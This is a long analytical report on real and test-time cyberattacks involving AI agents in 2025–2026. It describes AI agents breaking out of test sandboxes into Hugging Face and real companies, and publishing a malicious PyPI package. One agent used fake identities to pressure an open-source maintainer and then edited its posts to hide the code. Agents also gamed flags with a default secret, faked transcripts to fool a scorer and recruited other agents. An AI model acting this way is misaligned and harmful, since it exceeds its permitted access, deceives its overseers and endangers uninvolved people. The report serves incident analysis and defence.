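In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few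 points, such as before Claude exploited a flaw or used stolen credentials to reach other systems.

The operators first had to deceive Claude. They told it they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

In Anthropic's worked example, Claude scanned the target and found a vulnerability that let outsiders make a server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit, a person approved the attack, and Claude used the exploit to gain a foothold. This took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes. If each attack takes ten minutes of a person's time for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once. After getting in, Claude collected credentials from internal services and tested them on other systems.

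GTG-1002 wrote software to connect Claude to its tools, but most of these were open-source programs that security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. An AI acting alone would have to catch such errors itself, and each login attempt with an invented password could alert the target.

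Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces of the campaign, so outsiders can't check its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

### Six hundred firewalls

The next campaign needed much less skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

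The attacker got in through a misconfiguration and a weak credential. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet with only a password protecting them, so the attacker tried commonly reused passwords until one worked. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in the firewalls. The firewalls' settings files contained recoverable passwords for the network behind them. The attacker used AI to write programs that decrypted and sorted these files, then logged in to the victims' internal networks. At several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials.

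AWS believes the attacker was one Russian-speaking person or a small group, with limited technical ability and probably motivated by money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. Once, the attacker gave one of them the full layout of a victim's network and working credentials, and asked for a plan to get further in.

The AI's plans often failed when a target had patched its software or closed the connections the attack needed. The attacker couldn't work out what had gone wrong and moved on to easier victims. AWS learned all this because the attacker had left plans and stolen data on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker using the same AI services might have escaped notice.

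A method that succeeds on this scale may still be unlikely to work against a particular target. Suppose one exposed firewall in a thousand accepts a common password. An attacker who tries 600,000 firewalls will get into about 600, but one who wants a specific company's files has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through that company's firewall. A misaligned AI looking for spare computing power could use any of the 600. If it wanted a particular file, it would have to get past whatever protected that file.

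### Later campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show the range of footholds:

| Attackers | Foothold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Mainly phishing that abused genuine sign-in procedures | Email from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Mostly stolen credentials | Data from companies and thousands of their business customers |
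| A French-speaking activist | At several websites, a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking thief | Malicious instructions fed to an AI company's automated testing system | The company's keys for several AI services |

The Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware. If so, the agents kept modifying it until it went undetected. In the earlier formula for an intruder's chance of success, this lowers *d*, the probability that an attempt ends in detection.

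One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. In another intrusion, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later.

The attack on the AI company's testing system resembled phishing, except that the thief deceived software instead of a person. The thief then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days.

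### What attackers ask AI to do

Anthropic also used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to sort the requests of 793 attackers it banned between March 2025 and February 2026, and Verizon analysed the results. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Among techniques for getting into systems, phishing made up 44% and exploiting vulnerabilities 32%.

To find out whether attackers were asking AI for anything unusual, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

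This is good evidence that attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods, but weaker evidence that they invented nothing, because Verizon could measure rarity only within ATT&CK's existing categories. The data also count requests, which may not have led to successful break-ins. Phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, so Verizon suspects that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. Verizon also warned that AI was changing so quickly that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

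*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extended the analysis to 832 accounts and a full year. It found that 69% of the attackers used AI to develop malware or other capabilities, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement.

The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Part of the increase may come from better detection. The sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail, so it may not represent all attackers who use Claude.

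GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, 100, but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it had Claude chain the techniques together and decide what to do next, which a count of techniques doesn't measure.

### Had AI caused breaches by 2025?

Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and judged that breaches in 2025 were not "the direct result of AI". Its investigators still saw attackers using AI, mostly to gather information, deceive people and write malware. In one case, malware used an AI tool already on the victim's computer to search for access tokens.

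Mandiant's view is compatible with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because a handful of AI-run intrusions would hardly affect the overall findings of hundreds of investigations. "Direct result" is also a demanding standard, because a weak password is a human failure whether a person or an AI types it in, and the victim's records may not show which one did.

But the judgement was out of date by late 2026. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which drew partly on Mandiant's investigations, reported a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals doing this. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular program for managing computers. The criminals had planned a mass attack, but their own errors probably interfered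 with it, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit.

Attacks with less human involvement followed. In September, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reported a theft that took less than six hours. At the end of October, Mandiant and Google published advice in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on defending against "machine-speed intrusions".

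On 16 November, another edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that AI agents' role in attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one framework, without human input, exploited flaws that already had fixes. So by November 2026 AI could carry out an attack without a person approving each stage, whereas GTG-1002's operators had given that approval a year earlier.

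### Faster attacks and cheaper zero-days

These attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and against more targets. Anthropic says none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, but that the economics had changed. An attacker who no longer has to pay skilled people for every break-in can target victims who would once have been unprofitable.

AI also lets more people find zero-days, which used to take scarce expertise. A group of Chinese-speaking attackers that included two undergraduates set up AI agents to search the software of network equipment, and one of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The activist who broke into political websites also used Claude to develop the exploit for the WordPress flaw. Joyce said in 2016 that state hackers usually had easier options than zero-days, but those options were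 easier because they took less work from skilled people. AI reduces that difference, so an AI intruder may be able to get into a system even if its staff are careful and its settings are correct.

However, Otto reports that the automated tools in Google's November findings gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Criminals in another country may not mind if a victim notices them after they have taken the data. A misaligned AI whose operators can shut it down has more reason to stay hidden, so it might avoid the fastest methods.

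People made the most important choices in nearly all of these cases. They picked the targets, and they often determined the method through the tools they provided. Claude used network scanners and password crackers for GTG-1002 because the group had connected it to them. The cases are therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out these attacks, but weak evidence of which method it would choose on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which no person ordered, is better evidence of that.

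### Did criminals use AI to break codes?

Anthropic and AWS describe no case in which attackers used AI for cryptanalysis, and Verizon's analysis of AI misuse mentions none. The closest examples are attempts to bypass cryptography. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates guessed passwords offline and searched stolen data for signing keys. The FortiGate attacker tried to log in to more machines with stolen password hashes, which Windows stores in place of passwords. Some Windows logins accept the hash itself, so a thief doesn't need to recover the password.

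This absence is only weak evidence about what a more capable AI would do. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December came from tests of unreleased models, which these attackers didn't have.

Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. Someone who ran a downloadable model on their own computers could attempt cryptanalysis without any AI company noticing. But criminals do want access to the strongest models. The thief who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed.

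## Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests broke into computers outside those tests, or tried to. No person chose these targets or told the agents how to reach them. The agents mostly got in through exposed credentials, vulnerabilities and misconfigured services. One tried hard to deceive people and failed. Several got past cryptographic protection, but none broke an algorithm.

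Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of secret data, the flag, in a computer system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a specified vulnerability and must produce a working attack that uses it. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, using credentials they all shared.

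Agents had misused the package service before, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into the package service to get internet access. Four days later, another agent that was missing a scientific file used the service to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to exchange these messages, because the shared credentials let every agent write files.

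By 26 May agents had found a vulnerability that let them use the package service to fetch web pages. A month later they became administrators of the service by exploiting a faulty check on its tokens. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and said the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then found that the agents had created an administrator account. It rebuilt the service and removed the shared credentials.

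Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the following day. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting the package service again.

The earlier formula for an intruder's chance of success assumed that one detection ends the campaign. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and only the last alert led them to shut the test down for good. If a detection ends the campaign with probability *q*, the formula becomes

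*S* = *p*/(*p* + *qd*).

The noisy route in the earlier example, with *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10, succeeds 33% of the time if every detection ends the attempt, but 60% if only one in three does. Detection is less likely to stop an agent in a hacking test than to stop a burglar, because responders expect the agent to attack things.

### Thirteen hours inside Hugging Face

The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

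On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Some agents asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few got it.

Early the next morning, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset. When one of Hugging Face's servers opened the file, a software flaw exposed the server's settings, which included credentials for the company's working systems. Eleven and a half hours later, another agent used a different flaw to run commands on a server. Hundreds of agents joined in. They took control of one machine, copied its credentials and used them on the next. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

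By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They ran part of the attack from another organisation's test application, which accepted commands without requiring a login. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

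Meanwhile, other agents were attacking OpenAI itself. On 9 July, one replaced a trusted software image in the package service with a malicious copy, but no other machine ran it. On 19 July, agents noticed that the machine running their sandbox had a recently published flaw in its kernel, the core of its operating system. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it, and took control of the machine. Using credentials from that machine and elsewhere, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. The kernel flaw is an example of the delay Verizon measured.

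### What happened to the cryptography

OpenAI's package service checked signed tokens to decide what each user could do. On 26 June an agent made a token that claimed administrator rights. The agent didn't have the signing key, so the token's signature was invalid. The part of the service that renews tokens accepted the token anyway and issued a new one with administrator rights and a valid signature. The signature algorithm had worked correctly, but the software did not act on the result.

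After OpenAI closed this route, the agents used a zero-day on 13 July to run code inside the rebuilt service, copied its signing key and made their own administrator token. At Hugging Face, they had already used stolen signing material to make a token and download a 731-megabyte private test file.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it and a program for making tokens. The earlier agents had left these in a part of the package service's storage that could be read without a login. The new agents decrypted the key and regained administrator access. OpenAI notes that they didn't have to keep hidden software running on the service, because they could make a new token at any time.

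The administrator token of 13 July was signed with RSA. Keys for this type of token normally have at least 2,048 bits, far more than published factoring methods can break. The agents read the key from the machine that was using it. They could have copied a post-quantum key in the same way.

They also got past the cryptography that protected their own test. ExploitGym computes each flag with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody should be able to calculate without a secret value. Within an hour of the first message on the main message board, an agent suggested that the test still used the default secret, which it said was public. Another agent compared a flag calculated with that secret to a real one, and they matched. Because the secret was publicly available, agents could from then on calculate the flag for any task without breaking the hash function.

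Some of the agents used cryptography for defence. They had trouble with impersonation on the message board, so they developed a scheme for signing their messages.

All of this is bypassing, as this report uses the term, and it resembles earlier cases of stolen keys, such as Storm-0558. The agents would have had more reason to try cryptanalysis if OpenAI had kept the signing key in separate hardware that never releases it and had fixed every faulty check.

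### Claude and three real companies

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the tests, had noticed.

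Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The test's fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real website, broke in, and obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's web application with credentials from a debug page (which developers use to diagnose faults) that the company had left exposed. It also used SQL injection, a very common attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text, and the website runs them. The model stopped when it realised the company was real.

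In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. To register there, it needed an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. Claude tried to get money to pay for a phone number, including by looking for cryptocurrency, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

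The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's malicious code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into a database. Claude didn't have to deceive anyone in conversation or find a flaw in PyPI. The company's scanner apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

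Claude used no complex vulnerabilities in these incidents. According to Anthropic, Claude's methods included exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. This is consistent with the breach statistics, but those statistics might never have included these break-ins, because the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case, which it found in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

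### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also had the developers' hacking filters switched off, because it wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In late July it ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks.

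According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs.

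UK AISI's rate of one in five can't be compared directly with the six in 141,006 from Anthropic's first search, because all of UK AISI's agents had internet access and faced the same difficult challenge. Its runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the change.

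The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to follow. One recipient suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI's security staff noticed the agent only because it was sending data through Tor, an anonymity network. It was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. The staff found no resulting harm, and no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox.

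One refusal is little evidence that people are hard to deceive. Suppose a fake contributor has a 3% chance of getting malicious code past any one maintainer. If it can approach 100 projects independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 95%.

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since maintainers warn each other and GitHub closes fake accounts. But UK AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that whether they failed depended on people being careful.

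Outside any hacking test, an agent called MJ Rathbun also put pressure on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. According to Anthropic's alignment researchers, the maintainer rejected a code change the agent had offered, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained its behaviour by replaying the attack on a simulated internet. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses the history into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting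 that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue. In separate trials, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone real.

With about four facts about the victim added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition still changed the model's behaviour far more than the 16 facts had.

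Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models often gave bad reasons for thinking that the victim was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for Claude and inferred that an AI maintained it, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. In other attacks, the models didn't discuss whether the victim was real. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm.

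### Which methods worked

The table combines the incidents by organisation. A dash means that the organisation's main account describes no such attempt.

| Method | OpenAI's agents | Claude in Anthropic's tests | Agents in UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | Succeeded, with zero-days | Already open through a misconfiguration | UK AISI allowed it |
| Using exposed or stolen credentials | Succeeded | Succeeded | – |
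| Using misconfigured or unprotected services | Succeeded | Succeeded | – |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities in the target | Succeeded | Succeeded | – |
| Planting malicious software for others to run | Planted, but nobody ran it | Succeeded on 15 systems | Failed |
| Deceiving people or their AI assistants | – | – | Failed |
| Breaking a cryptographic algorithm | – | – | – |

The agents seem to have used as much skill as the barrier required. OpenAI's faced a closed sandbox and found zero-days, while Claude had an open connection and needed only weak passwords and a debug page. The models and tasks also differed, so the barrier may not fully explain the difference in methods. But the pattern fits the idea that how sophisticated an attack must be depends on the target, and it suggests that an agent may turn to harder methods once someone has removed the easy ones.

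### Accident or misalignment?

All these agents were misaligned by this report's definition, which covers methods as well as goals. The organisations disagree about how much the break-ins reflect the models and how much they reflect the tests.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. It treats the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend.

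The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. No OpenAI model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products.

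Other findings in the same report make the incident look less like an outlier. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, because it sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. Neither this nor the spreadsheet exercise in May was a hacking task. The rare combination explains the size of the July attack better than it explains why the agents were willing to break into systems.

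Wijk and Cotra of METR, with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group, put more weight on what the agents knew. They write that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched found the message board. Of the 533 active on it during the main attack, over 90% took part.

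The agents also tried to hide their cheating. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' set contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, but never wrote that they wanted to fool people.

Wijk and colleagues had six days and a very large number of long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most want to know about a misaligned AI.

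In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Claude had said so too. Anthropic revised its judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The company said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

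Its experiments support the later view. During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise this when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the task's history. When Anthropic made the evidence within the task clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It seems to have reached whichever conclusion would let it continue. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

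Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or concealed what it had done. The UK incident, which Anthropic assessed separately, fits this description less well because Mythos 5 used false names and edited its posts, though it was still trying to capture a flag.

The researchers also differ over why newer models do better. Anthropic thinks changes in training are probably responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from models noticing that they may be in an alignment test. Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replay, but it wrote about this possibility more often than earlier Anthropic models did. Not every new model is better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the two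 older OpenAI models it was compared with.

### Would a patient AI use the same methods?

The tests favoured software exploits. An agent that has spent hours trying to exploit one program is likely to try the same on the next obstacle, and OpenAI's agents had instructions to look for such exploits. An AI that acts against its operators while answering customers' emails might first think of asking someone for a password. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about the balance between attacks on software and attacks on people than the first four rows of the table suggest. Exposed credentials are a partial exception, because agents used them without being instructed to.

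The agents were also in a hurry and careless about being detected. They were trying to get a flag or find a way to fool a scorer before their time ran out, so discovery of the break-in a week later would hardly have affected the result. OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic that they crashed the service they depended on, which an AI trying to remain at large for months would avoid.

Such an AI would probably value signing keys even more than these agents did. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An intruder with the signing key doesn't need an account that responders can find and delete, but it loses access when the owner replaces the key, and then has to steal the new one. If it had broken the signature algorithm, it could compute the new signing key from its public key without another break-in. Cryptanalysis would therefore be more useful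 to an AI that wanted lasting access than to one that wanted a flag.

A misaligned AI might also deceive other AI agents. OpenAI's agents rarely approached people, but some recruited other agents, looking for those with little of their budget left and persuading them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. A misaligned AI inside a company that uses many agents might find it easier to persuade one of them than a member of staff.

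The known cases are only those that somebody detected. The evidence is still better than in ordinary breach reports, because the organisations kept transcripts, which include failed attempts. But investigators have to know what to search for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began by searching for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would probably have missed an agent that stayed in its sandbox and tried to break a public key mathematically.

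## Controlled experiments on networks and on people

How far agents got in the 2026 incidents depended partly on what their testers and victims happened to leave open. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the target, give several models the same task, and record failures as well as successes. In such experiments, AI agents have taken over a well-secured simulated network without human help, and AI-written emails have got people to click links about as often as emails written by human experts. None of the experiments gave an agent a choice between a weakened cryptographic algorithm and an easier route, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of which route they would choose.

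### Simulated company networks

UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, to test whether AI agents can carry out whole attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. In both, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, so neither tests whether it could get one by phishing an employee.

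In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

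A small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is *s*<sup>32</sup>. A model needs *s* = 96.3% to finish 30% of the time and *s* = 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so their success rate per try may be lower than these figures.

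UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer than it did.

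| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. All twelve were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on others. The paper also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

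GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing to solve Zero Energy. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier hypothetical attack on an elliptic-curve key, at 2<sup>64</sup> steps, would cost about $2 million, as much as nearly 12,000 typical runs on Zero Energy.

The ranges leave out the people who might catch the intruder. Zero Energy had no security team watching. UK AISI says its earlier ranges also lacked defensive tools and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. In the earlier formula *S* = *p*/(*p* + *d*), this makes *d* zero, so any agent that can succeed will eventually succeed.

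Speed matters much more when defenders are watching. If they had a 5% chance of catching and removing the agent in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 45% chance of lasting the 15.4 hours it typically needed. The older GPT-6 Astra, which typically needed 42.6 hours, would have an 11% chance. A more careful agent might set off fewer alerts but take longer.

UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. This matters less for the question of a misaligned AI, because developers sometimes run their own models without these safeguards, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

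### Harder targets

Well-defended systems are where an AI would be most likely to need cryptanalysis, and they still resisted at least one set of tests. Irregular, the company that supplied the tests in which Claude broke into real organisations, also has a test called FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

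| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there were only seven Elite challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The successful attacks were on targets such as browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

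OpenAI's own tests had a different result. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two sets of tests had different targets, so both results may be right. But a system that withstood every attack in one test may still fall to a different model or a longer attempt.

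### A university's real network

Simulated networks contain only what their designers put there. To see what AI agents would find on a real network, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had them attack about 8,000 machines in a university's computer science department (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Ten professional testers attacked the same network, each for up to about ten hours. The agents and testers all started with an ordinary student's access.

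The researchers built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that each investigate a target. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models, including Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed version came second, behind one professional and ahead of nine. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were genuine, compared with six of 11 for the GPT-5 version. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page.

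The paper lists every finding. Sorted by kind, the genuine ones are:

| Kind of weakness | Mixed version | GPT-5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords, or services and files open to people who should not have access | 7 | 3 |
| Outdated software, or a flaw in a network service | 2 | 0 |
| Careless website settings or revealing error messages | 0 | 3 |
| A broken encryption or signature algorithm | 0 | 0 |

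The professionals found more software flaws, including one that exposed passwords through SQL injection, but they also found many of the same poorly secured systems. Six of the ten reported a weakness in a Dell remote-management controller, typically a default password. Eight found a device that let anyone on the network control a Windows computer.

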